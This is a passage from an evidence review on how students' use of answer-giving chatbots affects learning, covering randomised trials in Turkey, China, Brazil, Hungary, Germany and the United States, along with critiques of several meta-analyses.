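A survey or a sample of conversations shows students' habits at one point in time, but those habits might change once students see their exam results. Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati (2026), in *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning*, followed 68 undergraduates in two runs of a course on reading and criticising research papers. The students could use AI for their weekly assignments if they reported how, and 23 of them did so at least once. The students then did the same kind of task without AI in three midterm exams.

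| Midterm | Average without AI use | Average with AI use | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 79.6 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| Second | 74.7 | 70.6 | 4.1 |
| Third | 82.2 | 80.5 | 1.8 |

Only the first gap was statistically significant. Park and colleagues infer that most students learned to fit their use of AI to their own learning, and some details support this. The 16 light users, who used AI for up to a third of their submissions, cut back as the course went on. On average, three of them used it for each assignment before the first midterm, and one did after the second.

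The study is observational, though, so the students who used AI may have started out weaker and caught up with practice. The gap also halved at the second midterm because the non-users did worse, while the users' average hardly changed. The seven heavy users, who used AI for at least half of their submissions, stayed 7 to 8 points behind the light users on all three exams. Some of the heavy users used it more as the course went on.

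How students used AI may also have mattered. Those who mostly gave the chatbot their own drafts or ideas scored about 10 points higher on the first midterm than those who mostly had it generate content, but the difference later disappeared. One heavy user who asked only for summaries of the papers fell from 65% to 48% and then 38%. Another used AI for almost everything except writing complete answers, and rose from 69% to 79%. These patterns are only suggestive because the groups had just 7 and 14 students. The categories were also hard to apply, since the two researchers who coded the reports at first agreed barely more often than chance and had to resolve their disagreements by discussion.

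If students do adjust, this course made it unusually easy, because the exams closely matched the assignments and the first exam came early enough for students to change their approach. A student whose only exam is at the end of the year doesn't get that early warning.

### Why students ask for full solutions

Students most readily cite convenience and lack of time as their reasons. Among the physics majors, 71% agreed that if they used AI, it would probably be because it was more convenient than office hours, and 65% agreed that it would probably be because of deadline pressure. Logs also show the effect of time pressure. Nearly half of all use of the optional tools that Kobler and colleagues studied fell in a single week, and almost 60% of the semester's use of one biochemistry tutor came in one exam week. Students' messages also became much shorter around assessments. A busy week doesn't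 in itself mean that students were outsourcing their work, since they also revise before exams, but short, blunt requests leave less room for explanation.

Grades matter too. When Stephenson and Armstrong asked students what made them more likely to use AI, 47% chose improving the quality of their work and 45% chose saving time. Only 19% said they learned more with AI than without it. About 42% thought AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject, so they could expect a full solution to earn marks as well as save time. Grading only for completion doesn't remove the temptation. Park and colleagues' assignments were graded that way, and even the light users asked the chatbot to generate answers more often than they asked for any other kind of help.

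There is less evidence on difficulty and low interest. In *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant available to about 2,000 students in spring 2024. They found heavier use in introductory courses than in advanced ones, and much of the use was for homework. Beginners may ask more because they get stuck more, but introductory courses may also set more exercises that are easy to paste in. Neither the British poll nor the physics survey offered boredom or difficulty as a reason, so they can't show how much these matter.

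Many students already believe that getting full solutions from AI can reduce how much they learn. In the physics survey, 53% got solutions from AI more often than they thought was best for learning, and only 4% did so less often. Among the American teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, 39% felt they were missing out on learning when they used it to complete assignments.

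## What do trials find when students practise with a chatbot that gives answers?

In the two most informative trials, students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did better while they had it but worse on an exam without it. The losses were modest, and they disappeared or turned into gains when researchers told the same model to give hints without revealing the answer. People often cite two other trials, one on what students remember after six weeks and one on a whole university course, but flaws in both make their results hard to interpret.

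### The Turkish high school trial

The best-known trial is the Turkish one mentioned earlier. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues first described it in the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), then published it in PNAS in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. It ran in autumn 2023 at a large high school, with nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics.

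Every session had three parts. First, the teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered and solved an example or two on the board. Students then worked on practice problems. Finally, they took an exam without books, notes or laptops, in which each problem resembled one they had just practised. In one grade 11 session, students practised finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, and the exam asked for the line through (1, −2) perpendicular to −x + 2y = 4. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, so they had a reason to get the practice problems right by any means available.

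The groups differed only in how they practised. Some classes had their textbook and notes but no devices. The others got laptops with one of two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The first, GPT Base, worked much like ChatGPT. It was given the exercise and instructed to tutor the student, but also to follow the student's instructions carefully, and it usually gave the solution when asked. The second, GPT Tutor, was a guided tutor, meaning a chatbot instructed to give hints and ask questions but withhold the full solution. Its instructions also included the correct solution and a list of mistakes teachers expected.

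The school places students in classes at random, except in its honours classes, which the researchers left out of the main analysis. The researchers assigned whole classes to the three groups. Graduate students from other institutions marked the papers, so teachers' expectations of their own students couldn't affect the scores. In a few sessions, a class assigned a chatbot didn't get it, in one case because the laptops came late. The researchers still counted these as chatbot classes, which keeps the comparison random, and leaving them out hardly changes the results.

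The table shows scores out of 100. The figure for each of the two chatbots is the average score of the group without AI plus that chatbot's estimated effect, adjusted for students' earlier grades, their teacher and who marked the paper.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score (no AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

News reports usually give these results as percentages of the scores in the first row. GPT Base raised practice scores by 13.7 points, which is 48% of 28.4, and GPT Tutor raised them by 36.1 points, or 127%. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 5.4 points lower, which is 17% of 32.1. That gap is about a third of the 17-point drop that a reader might infer from "17% worse". It equals 0.19 SD, almost the same as the loss in the fraction experiment.

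The size of the loss depends on the analysis. Bastani and colleagues' preregistered analysis, a plain comparison of group averages, gives a loss of 3.5 points. Other versions, which add the honours classes or adjust for more of the students' characteristics, give between 4 and 7. All of these losses are larger than chance would easily produce, so I am more confident that there was a loss than that it was 17%.

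Students who used GPT Tutor scored 0.4 points lower than the group without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The true effect plausibly lies between about 3 points worse and 2 points better, so a loss as large as the GPT Base group's is unlikely. A large benefit is also unlikely, even though the GPT Tutor group's practice scores were more than double those of the group without AI.

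The problems were hard, and some came from university entrance exams. Students with only a textbook earned little more than a quarter of the practice marks. GPT Base students earned far more in practice but did worse on the exam. Research on productive struggle would predict this for students who have already had a lesson on the topic. Weaker students gained more from GPT Base during practice, which narrowed the gap between them and stronger students, but the gap returned to its usual size in the exam.

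### Copying or wrong answers?

Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the loss. GPT-4's errors might have misled students, or students might have used the chatbot as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking. Comparing the two chatbots can't separate these explanations, because GPT Tutor both had the correct solutions and withheld them from students. The researchers therefore looked at what students typed and at what happened on the problems GPT-4 tended to get wrong.

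Depending on the session, between half and two thirds of students' first messages to GPT Base about a problem repeated the exercise or asked for the answer. Only 8% to 15% asked for help in words such as "help me solve this". With GPT Tutor, students increasingly asked for help or proposed their own answers, and by the fourth session they most often began with an attempted answer. Students spent 15.5 minutes per session with GPT Base and about two minutes longer with GPT Tutor. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Tech & Learning that students potentially use generative AI "as an answer machine" (*High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse*). The messages support his description of what students wanted, but they don't show that the students who asked for answers were the ones who did worse on the exam.

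To measure the errors, the researchers sent GPT Base the question "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right 51% of the time, but it nearly always solved some problems and nearly always failed on others. This variation makes it possible to test whether wrong solutions misled students. If they did, students who used GPT Base should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice version the chatbot usually got wrong.

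Students' practice scores depended heavily on whether GPT-4 made errors. On a problem that GPT-4 always solved correctly, GPT Base raised scores by an estimated 36 points, about as much as GPT Tutor did. On a problem where GPT-4 always used a wrong method, students with GPT Base scored about 9 points lower than students with only a textbook. Arithmetic errors lowered scores about as much as wrong methods did, although high school students should find arithmetic errors easier to catch. Bastani and colleagues infer that many students copied the answers without reading them.

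GPT-4's wrong methods during practice had no statistically significant effect on scores for the matching exam problem, and the researchers conclude that copying caused most of the harm. They may well be right, but the estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with a chatbot that always used the wrong method lowering scores on that problem by 11 points or raising them by 5. Arithmetic errors came closer to having a detectable effect. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that students would have lost about 3.5 of the 5.4 points even if GPT-4 had made no errors, but that 3.5 is not statistically distinguishable from zero either. The fraction experiment is better evidence that copying does harm by itself, because its chatbot made no errors.

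After each exam, the researchers asked students how much they had learned and how well they had done. GPT Base's students rated both about as highly as the students without AI did, although they scored lower. GPT Tutor's students also misjudged their results, rating their exam performance higher than the other groups rated theirs. Students in these classes could not see how they would have done with the textbook alone. Students in both chatbot groups were also willing to give up more exam time for AI help than students without AI, about two minutes more for GPT Base and four for GPT Tutor.

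### ChatGPT compared with a search engine

*Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?*, a January 2026 working paper by Andy Tao Li, De Liu and Teng Ye, compares ChatGPT with a search engine, which is less demanding than a textbook and closer to what students used before 2022. The randomised trial involved 583 students in 12 analytics courses at Chinese universities. According to *The Answer Machine*, a review of the paper published by Humanitarians AI, students practised with a search engine, standard ChatGPT or a guided version of ChatGPT, and then took an exam on paper. The exam problems matched the practice problems in topic, difficulty and format.

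Students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher than the search-engine group in practice but 4.18 points lower on the exam. The pattern was the same as in Turkey, even though these students were older, studied another subject and were compared with a group that could look things up online. The lower exam scores therefore don't seem to depend on comparing the chatbot with a textbook.

The guided version used the same GPT-4 model with about 200 words of added instructions to break the problem down, supply background knowledge and let the student reach the final answer. Its users scored 9.23 points higher on the exam than the search-engine group, and so 13.41 points higher than the users of standard ChatGPT. *The Answer Machine* reports that the effects persisted in an assessment weeks later.

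GPT Tutor produced no net gain in Turkey. One possible reason this guided chatbot did so much better is that its students knew more to begin with. Within the Chinese trial, students who were more familiar with the course or had more experience of chatbots gained more from the guided version. A hint is useful to someone who can take the next step, and many of the Turkish students, who scored around 30 out of 100, perhaps could not. But the two trials also differed in the instructions, the subject and the control group, any of which could explain the gap.

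On questions where students choose from given options, such as multiple choice, standard ChatGPT lowered exam scores by 7.7 points, well above the average loss. This may be because students only have to copy a letter from the chatbot, while an open question at least makes them write out a solution.

Users of standard ChatGPT spent about a minute on each problem, and users of the guided version spent about half a minute more. In the guided group, each extra minute of practice was associated with 4.3 more points on the exam. In the standard group, extra time made no detectable difference. *The Answer Machine* therefore calls time spent with standard ChatGPT "cognitively inert". That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers did not control how long anyone practised, and students who took longer with standard ChatGPT may have found the course harder. In the geometry study described earlier,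 students who thought longer about a complete answer did tend to learn more.

As with the Turkish students, these students' impressions were a poor guide to how much they learned. Users of standard ChatGPT rated their productive mental effort higher than users of the guided version did, although they learned less. Students rated the guided version as more useful but used the standard one 12.9% more often.

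### What students remember after six weeks

The Turkish students took each exam within minutes of practising, and such a small difference in scores could shrink or grow later. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui describes a trial with a much longer delay. He randomly divided 120 business undergraduates at a Brazilian university into two groups. Each student had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on an assigned topic in artificial intelligence. One group could use ChatGPT freely, while the other could use textbooks, course notes, library databases and ordinary web searches, but no chatbots.

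About 45 days later, Barcaui gave the students an unannounced test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the other group 6.85. The difference of 0.68 standard deviations is more than three times the loss in Turkey.

The ChatGPT group also studied much less, averaging 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap shrank from 1.1 points to 0.65 but remained statistically significant. Much of the harm may therefore have come from students stopping sooner. A student with other courses to prepare for might reasonably accept a score about one point lower out of ten to save 2.6 hours, though nobody presented the students with that choice.

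Several things make the size of this effect doubtful:

- Only 85 of the 120 students took the test. The two groups lost almost the same number of people, but that doesn't show that they lost the same kind of people.
- Barcaui did not check whether the second group really avoided chatbots. If some of them used one, the true effect would probably be larger than the measured one.
- Each student prepared a single topic, while the test covered all of them equally.

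The last problem is the most serious. Most of the questions were on topics that a student had at best heard about in other students' talks, so it is hard to see how using ChatGPT to prepare one talk could lower test scores so much.

The trial can't support Barcaui's further conclusion that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, because he didn't test anyone straight after the talks. His forgetting curves start both groups at 100% and fall to their scores on day 45, so a group that had learned less would look the same as one that had forgotten more. The students were preparing talks, so the trial tested studying with a chatbot in general and gives little evidence about taking full solutions to exercises.

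### An experiment that students stopped

Benedek and Sziklai (2025), in *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes*, report an attempt to cover a whole semester. They teach operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport, at Corvinus University of Budapest. In an earlier year, one of their students handed in solutions to other students' exam questions along with his own, because he had given a chatbot the whole program that generated the exams and copied the output without reading it.

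A trial in spring 2025 randomly divided about 95 students into two groups. One could use AI in class and in exams, while the other took its exams on computers without internet access. To keep the grades fair, the lower-scoring group received enough extra points after each test to make the averages equal. Before these adjustments, the AI group scored 12.6 out of 18 on the first midterm, compared with 10.9 for the offline group, and 11.5 compared with 5.9 on the second. Because the AI group could use AI during the exams, the comparison doesn't show which group had learned more.

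The main measure was to be a paper test that both groups would take without AI just before the final exam. But students in the offline group felt the arrangement was unfair. Some went to the press, including one who complained to a Hungarian news site that no bonus points could make up for the extra hours of study while others finished in minutes with AI. One student went to the state secretary for higher education, who objected to the experiment. A week before the exam period, the university merged the groups and let everyone use AI in the final exam.

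On the paper test, the group allowed to use AI all semester scored slightly higher, with 30.1 correct answers out of 50 compared with 27.7. The difference was statistically significant and contradicted Benedek and Sziklai's prediction. But it doesn't show that AI helped, because the offline students had just learned they wouldn't have to rely on their own knowledge in the final exam, and many may have stopped studying.

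Benedek and Sziklai nevertheless conclude that uncontrolled AI use lowered students' knowledge by 20 to 40 percentage points compared with earlier years. They point out that the questions were true-or-false, so guessing alone would give 25 correct answers, and a score of 30 suggests that a student knew about ten of the answers. But the paper test counted for only 10 of the course's 100 points, and the researchers had deliberately made it unimportant enough for students to ignore. In earlier years, students had taken exams that decided their grade, and they could look things up online during them. This comparison therefore can't show how much of the drop is due to AI and how much to an offline test that hardly mattered.

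They also found that scores on the paper test matched the other exam results more closely in the offline group, and they see this as a sign of genuine learning. A simpler explanation for much of the closer match is that the offline group took its midterms without AI. Scores on two unaided tests naturally match each other more closely than scores on an unaided test match those on a test taken with a chatbot's help.

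### Would students lose as much today?

The Turkish and Chinese trials are therefore the main evidence that practising with an answer-giving chatbot lowers exam scores. Both used GPT-4, and current models are much better at mathematics. If the Turkish estimates still held, a chatbot that made no errors would raise practice scores by about 36 points instead of 14 and lower exam scores by about 3.5 points instead of 5.4. This assumes that students would behave as they did in 2023, but they might copy more from a chatbot that is nearly always right because they would have less reason to check its work.

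GPT Base was also unusually convenient for its time. Its instructions already included the exercise, so a student could get a solution by typing four words. Today a student can get much the same convenience by photographing a worksheet, so this is a weaker reason than it once seemed to doubt that the result applies to ordinary homework.

Other features of the classroom may have kept the loss small. The students practised for a fixed period, with a teacher in the room and an exam to follow. At home, a student who gets her answers in five minutes can stop studying, and the shorter study times in Barcaui's trial suggest that many would. But a student at home can also return to the topic before her exam, which the Turkish students had no chance to do.

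Four sessions are too few to show whether such losses add up over a school year or fade as students learn to use the chatbot better. The Turkish students showed little sign of adjusting. Although every session ended with a graded exam, requests for the answer rose from 29% of first messages to GPT Base in the first session to 36% in the last.

The four trials also covered a narrow range of subjects, namely mathematics, analytics and the basics of artificial intelligence. In the two stronger trials, the exam problems closely matched the practice problems. Contractor and Reyes, whose students wrote essays, found that the group with AI did better on the unaided tests.

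## Why do some trials find no harm, or a gain?

The clearest gain comes from a trial in which most students who used AI asked it for explanations. Students with access to AI also spent less of their time writing and more of it reading. Other trials report no effect but were too small to rule out a loss like the one in Turkey. Some meta-analyses report large benefits, but these results are less trustworthy, partly because they can include work done with AI's help as a measure of learning.

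### An essay assignment that went better with AI

Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States in spring 2025. Each student got one of three topics that few of them knew much about: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. Starting from a short introductory text, they had up to 35 minutes to learn about their topic and write an essay of about 500 words. Half of them, chosen at random, could use AI and had ChatGPT open in their browser. The others could search the web but not use AI.

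Everyone then took a five-question test without any help. About a week later they returned for a ten-question test and a second essay, both unannounced and again without help. Only 5% had looked anything up in the meantime. The table shows how far ahead the group with AI access was.

| | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test (no AI) | 0.28 SD | 0.21 SD |
| Essay quality | 0.34 SD (AI allowed) | 0.24 SD (no AI) |

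The first essay reflects performance with AI help, since a detector flagged far more of the AI group's text as machine-written. The other three results come from work done without AI. About 30% of the students who could use AI didn't, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. It was an estimated 0.41 SD on the first test and 0.30 SD on the second.

Cheating makes the same-day test result less certain. Students in the AI group admitted more often to using forbidden help during that test, perhaps because ChatGPT was still open. Leaving out everyone who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody reported cheating or was seen doing it a week later, so cheating is less likely to have affected the later results, but they are also less precise. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap as large as the one on the later test about 7% of the time, and one as large as the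 essay gap about 8% of the time. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large loss and weaker evidence for a lasting gain.

Both groups worked for about 33 minutes. Students without AI spent 53% of that time on writing activities and 44% on reading and searching. Students with AI access spent about 5 percentage points less of their time on writing, and nearly all of that difference went to reading and searching. They also enjoyed the task somewhat more.

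### How the same chatbot can raise or lower learning

Contractor and Reyes explain their results with a mathematical model of a student who divides her effort between research and writing. Both add to her knowledge. Writing also improves her essay, and so does knowing more. In the simplest version, where every weight equals 1:

- knowledge = research + writing
- essay quality = writing + knowledge

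She values a unit of knowledge and a unit of essay quality at 1 each. Doing *x* units of an activity tires her, which subtracts *x*²/2 from the value she gets, so the amount that a little more effort subtracts grows in proportion to *x*. She stops when a little more effort would subtract more than it adds.

Without AI, a unit of research gives her one unit of knowledge, which is worth 1 in itself and another 1 because it improves the essay, so she does 2 units of research. A unit of writing also gives her one unit of knowledge, worth 2, and adds 1 by improving the essay directly, so she does 3 units of writing. She ends up with 5 units of knowledge.

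AI can change this in two ways. The first is by tutoring her, which makes her research more productive. Suppose each unit of research now gives her 1.5 units of knowledge. If she still writes the essay herself, a unit of research is worth 3, so she does 3 units. Her knowledge rises to 7.5, with 4.5 (1.5 × 3) from research and 3 from writing.

She can also have the AI write the essay. Her own knowledge then no longer affects its quality, so a unit of knowledge is worth only 1 to her. She does 1.5 units of research and 1 unit of writing, such as taking notes, and ends up with 3.25 units of knowledge (1.5 × 1.5 + 1). That is less than she would have learned without AI, even though she had the same good tutor.

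| Knowledge from each unit of research | She writes the essay | The AI writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no tutoring benefit) | 5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 11 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 15.5 | 7.25 |

If a student has AI write her essay, she ends up knowing as much as she would have without AI when its tutoring doubles what she learns from research. She ends up knowing less if the tutoring helps less than that, and more if it helps more.

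The class average also depends on how many students delegate. In the second row, a student who writes gains 2.5 units compared with having no AI, and one who delegates loses 1.75. The class gains 1.2 units on average if 3 students in 10 delegate, but loses about 0.5 if 7 in 10 do. Two trials of the same chatbot could therefore find opposite effects and both be correct.

In the model, a student may also delegate when the AI writes worse than she does. In the second row, her own essay would have a quality of 10.5, but she would accept any AI essay above about 7.4 because delegating saves her effort. Delegating becomes more tempting as the AI's writing improves and less tempting as its tutoring improves. Newer chatbots are better at both, and we can't predict from the model which effect will be stronger.

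The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody knows how large the tutoring benefit is in these units. Contractor and Reyes also designed the model to account for their results, so its fit to the average gain isn't independent evidence for it. They assume that a student learns nothing from the AI's essay even if she reads it. That may be reasonable for an essay, but a full solution to an algebra problem might serve as a worked example that she learns from.

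Students who had the AI write for them should lose their advantage once they work alone, while students who had it explain concepts should keep theirs. This prediction can be checked because a research assistant read the chat logs and sorted the students by how they had used ChatGPT. The table compares each group with the students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

| What the AI did | Students | Test, same day | Test, week later | Essay, same day | Essay, week later |
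|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained or gave feedback | 46 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Both | 20 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Wrote text | 7 | 0.29 | −0.24 | 1.50 | −0.14 |

The pattern matches the prediction, but the last row covers only seven students. Their test result a week later could easily be due to chance. The fall in their essay scores is statistically clear but almost inevitable, since the AI had written most of their first essays. The sorting of students into groups is also uncertain, because a language model given the same logs put 18 students in that group, not seven.

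The researchers also did not assign students to these groups at random. The seven knew more about their topics at the start than those who asked for explanations, with 43% correct on the first quiz compared with 27%. The 20 students who asked for both text and explanations did about as well a week later as those who only asked for explanations, which suggests that having some text written does little harm to a student who also works to understand the topic.

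### More exercises, but the same test score

Two laboratory experiments on programming found no significant effect in either direction. In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) gave German university students, nearly all beginners, 45 minutes to learn Python. The course had 24 short parts, each with an explanation, an example and an exercise. Some students had a chatbot running GPT-3.5 next to the exercises. Everyone answered 20 programming questions without AI before the course and 20 similar ones after it, and earned one euro for each correct answer on the final test.

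In the first experiment, with 107 students, the laboratory's computers blocked copying and pasting. The researchers hadn't intended this, so they repeated the experiment with 69 students and let them copy and paste.

| | Exercises solved, no AI | Exercises solved, AI | Improvement on test, no AI | Improvement on test, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying blocked | 15.1 | 16.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Copying allowed | 14.3 | 18.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

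The only statistically significant difference was in the number of exercises solved when copying was allowed. Students with the chatbot solved almost four more, but their test scores didn't improve significantly more.

Adjusted for students' backgrounds and first test scores, the plausible effect on the final test ranges from about 1 question worse to 1.8 questions better in the first experiment, and from 0.9 worse to 2.8 better in the second. A loss as large as the Turkish one would be about 0.8 of a question here, so neither experiment rules it out.

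The problem is worse in a course experiment with only 57 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. If the students formed two equal groups and the analysis did not adjust for earlier grades, a true loss as large as the Turkish one would be statistically significant only about one time in nine. Detecting it four times out of five would take around 870 students.

The Python experiments show more about what students asked for. Lehmann and colleagues distinguish "substituting" (asking for the solution to an exercise) from "complementing" (asking for an explanation). When students could copy and paste, they sent 7.7 messages on average instead of 4.5, and nearly all the extra messages were requests for solutions. In 42% of these requests, the student hadn't yet tried the exercise.

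The researchers then compared the two groups that had the chatbot. Students who could copy and paste solved 1.7 more exercises than those who couldn't, and did about equally well on the final test. But among students who solved the same number of exercises, those who could copy and paste got 1.4 fewer test questions right. Lehmann and colleagues think students who ask for solutions cover more topics but understand each one less well.

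That reading goes a little too far, because an exercise counts as solved even if the chatbot did it. A student who solved ten exercises herself and pasted in chatbot answers to five is treated the same in this comparison as one who solved all fifteen, but she could well do worse on the test. The results suggest that the pasted exercises taught students little, but they don't show that students understood less of what they had worked out themselves.

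Lehmann and colleagues also studied 113 students in two Dutch graduate programming courses in spring 2023. They measured how closely each homework answer resembled ChatGPT's code, and used ChatGPT outages as a source of chance variation in access. Students whose earlier answers were more like ChatGPT's got lower grades on later questions. The estimated effect is hard to believe, because it implies that ten answers identical to ChatGPT's, rather than completely different, would lower later grades by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, in courses where the average grade was 0.95. Students could also use ChatGPT for the later questions, so this wasn't an unaided test.

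### Why meta-analyses report large benefits

Some experiments measure only how well students do with AI help. In one, more than 1,000 first-year students at Bocconi University in Italy wrote marketing recommendations for the university's shop, some with ChatGPT and some without. Students with ChatGPT scored almost a full point higher on a five-point scale, according to OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026). OpenAI, which collaborated on the experiment, reports no later test without ChatGPT. Some students also got training in causal reasoning, unrelated to AI, which widened their range of ideas but didn't raise their scores.

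A meta-analysis that counted those scores as learning would record a large benefit, and some pooled studies have a similar problem. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of people learning to program. In three of them, students in the AI group could still use AI in the final assessment. Access to AI in that assessment was the factor that best explained why the studies' results differed. Even with these three included, the average benefit was only 0.14 SD, which could easily be due to chance. The gain in programmers' productivity, which is a form of assisted performance, was 0.33 SD.

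Other studies give one group more help than the other. In a Chinese trial described by Contractor and Reyes, dental students learned practical skills either from videos or from the same videos plus ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT scored 0.67 SD higher on an unaided test, but adding a textbook or another hour with an instructor to the videos might have helped as much. Few studies check whether a benefit lasts. Of the 14 trials that Contractor and Reyes compare with their own, they list a separate retention test for only one.

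The most prominent meta-analysis reporting a large benefit has been retracted. Wang and Fan (2025) pooled 51 studies and found that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.87 SD. Readers had opened the paper 492,000 times before it was retracted, according to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026). One early critic pointed out that Wang and Fan hadn't assessed the quality of the studies, and that 33 of the 51 had fewer than 35 students in the ChatGPT group. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* describes many mistakes in the numbers that Wang and Fan took from the studies.

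Six days after the paper was published, other researchers posted a reanalysis of the same data. They found strong signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with favourable results are more likely to be published. The journal retracted the paper in April 2026, almost a year later, citing "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" without saying what they were.

Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026), in *LLAMA LIMA*, recount this history and describe an audit of 14 other published meta-analyses on AI in education, which found serious problems in every one. They update their own meta-analysis, on mathematics, every two months to correct errors and drop retracted studies. The November 2026 version combines 37 studies with 6,061 participants and finds an average benefit of 0.52 standard deviations, with no sign of publication bias.

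This is better evidence than the retracted paper, but it isn't specifically about full solutions. It covers many uses of AI, including some in which only the teacher uses it, to prepare lessons. Strohmaier and colleagues also find larger effects when AI supplements a teacher's instruction than when AI replaces it. Chatbots may work best alongside a teacher, or the students who had AI as a supplement may have had more teaching than the comparison group.

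Stricter rules for including studies give a smaller average benefit. Contractor and Reyes pooled only randomised trials with at least 50 students, an unaided test and a control group without AI. Across the 14 trials other than their own, the average benefit was 0.19 SD (plausible range 0.08 to 0.29), less than a quarter of the retracted estimate. Some of these trials used guided tutors or teacher-led lessons, so the average doesn't apply to students who use a chatbot alone and can get any answer they ask for.

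### Which differences between the trials matter?

The next table includes only trials in which students could use an ordinary chatbot, not those with guided tutors or teacher-led lessons. The figures come from the comparison by Contractor and Reyes, except for Python. The Python figures are rough adjustments, because the students with the chatbot had already scored higher on the test before the course.

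| Students | What they studied | Effect on unaided test (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish high school | Mathematics problems | −0.19 |
| Chinese medical interns | Children's heart disease | −0.07 |
| Munich undergraduates | A Java programming exercise | −0.01 |
| Nottingham students | Esperanto | 0.04 |
| Undergraduates | Construction engineering | 0.09 |
| German students | Python (two experiments) | about 0.1 and 0.2 |
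| Middlebury undergraduates | An unfamiliar technology | 0.28 |
| Chinese medical students | Orthopaedics | 0.40 |
| Cypriot dental students | Radiation biology | 0.52 |
| Chinese dental students | Practical dental skills | 0.67 |

Most of the individual effects are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain the large gap between the results from Turkey and Middlebury. The larger gains are mostly in subjects where students had to learn facts and ideas. The results closest to zero or below zero include mathematics and programming, where students had to practise a method. The result for medical interns is an exception, although both groups scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference.

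The dental students are an exception, since they were learning a practical skill and gained the most. A chatbot can explain how to prepare a tooth, but the student still has to do it. This suggests that the subject matters less than whether the chatbot can do the practice for the student. In Turkey, the chatbot could solve the same type of problem that was on the exam. At Middlebury, it could write the essay, but the test covered the topic, which students could learn about by reading ChatGPT's explanations. The Middlebury students also wrote slightly better essays a week later, perhaps because writing one more essay makes little difference to undergraduates who have been writing them for years.

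A trial in Berlin also fits this explanation. Students read parts of an economics textbook, and those who could question a chatbot about the text scored 0.34 SD higher on an unaided exam. Students who had to read alone for ten minutes before using the chatbot gained 0.13 SD, which wasn't statistically significant. Making students start alone showed no clear advantage, although reading a text is a different kind of effort from attempting a problem.

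Fixed study time probably helped in some of these trials. The Middlebury students gained little by finishing early, and most used the full 35 minutes. Contractor and Reyes warn that their results don't imply that AI will raise learning overall, because many students outside the laboratory use it to save time, as the Brazilian students did when preparing their talks. The Turkish students also practised for a set period but did worse, so fixed study time doesn't prevent a loss if students spend it copying.

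The evidence on prior knowledge is mixed. In the Python experiments, students who scored above average on the first test gained about 2.6 questions with the chatbot, while the others gained nothing. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that chatbots harm students who know less, but they found this harm only when comparing students who had solved the same number of exercises. The weaker students' overall scores were no lower with the chatbot. The Middlebury students gained despite knowing very little about their topics, but they were strong students in general and may have known better what to ask.

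According to the model, motivation should matter because students who care more about the grade than the knowledge have more reason to delegate. In Turkey, the practice problems counted towards students' grades. At Middlebury, both good essays and correct test answers earned students tickets in a prize draw, so they had a reason to learn the material.

The Python experiments are harder to explain this way. Students earned nothing for the exercises, were paid for each correct answer on the final test and couldn't leave early. They had good reason to practise, yet when they could copy and paste, 64% of their messages asked for solutions. Lehmann and colleagues suspect that students lacked the self-control to pass up the easier option for a later reward. Some may also have thought that seeing more solved exercises was the best way to prepare.

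Tool design can't explain the gains at Middlebury, where students used ordinary ChatGPT, but it can change how students use a chatbot. Blocking copy and paste alone made requests for solutions much rarer. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered randomly chosen students towards using the same AI for learning, for example through hints, written advice or a requirement to take notes. These experiments are stronger evidence than the chat logs. In four of them, the steered students did better on later tests, by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. They did no better in the other two, including the Esperanto trial, where written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores.

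## What do large data sets from ordinary schooling show?

Two large studies suggest that students who use chatbots as they please learn less. In a Chinese county, exam scores fell by about a fifth after students took up AI, a much bigger loss than in any of the trials. The loss is probably real, but oddities in the data cast doubt on its size. In the United States, college students now spend about a quarter less time on mathematics problems that they can paste into a chatbot, and they seem to have become somewhat worse at such problems in supervised tests. The estimated decline in their test performance is smaller than the Chinese one, and imprecise. Unlike the trials, both studies cover months or years of ordinary work, with whatever tools students chose.

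### A Chinese county over 30 months

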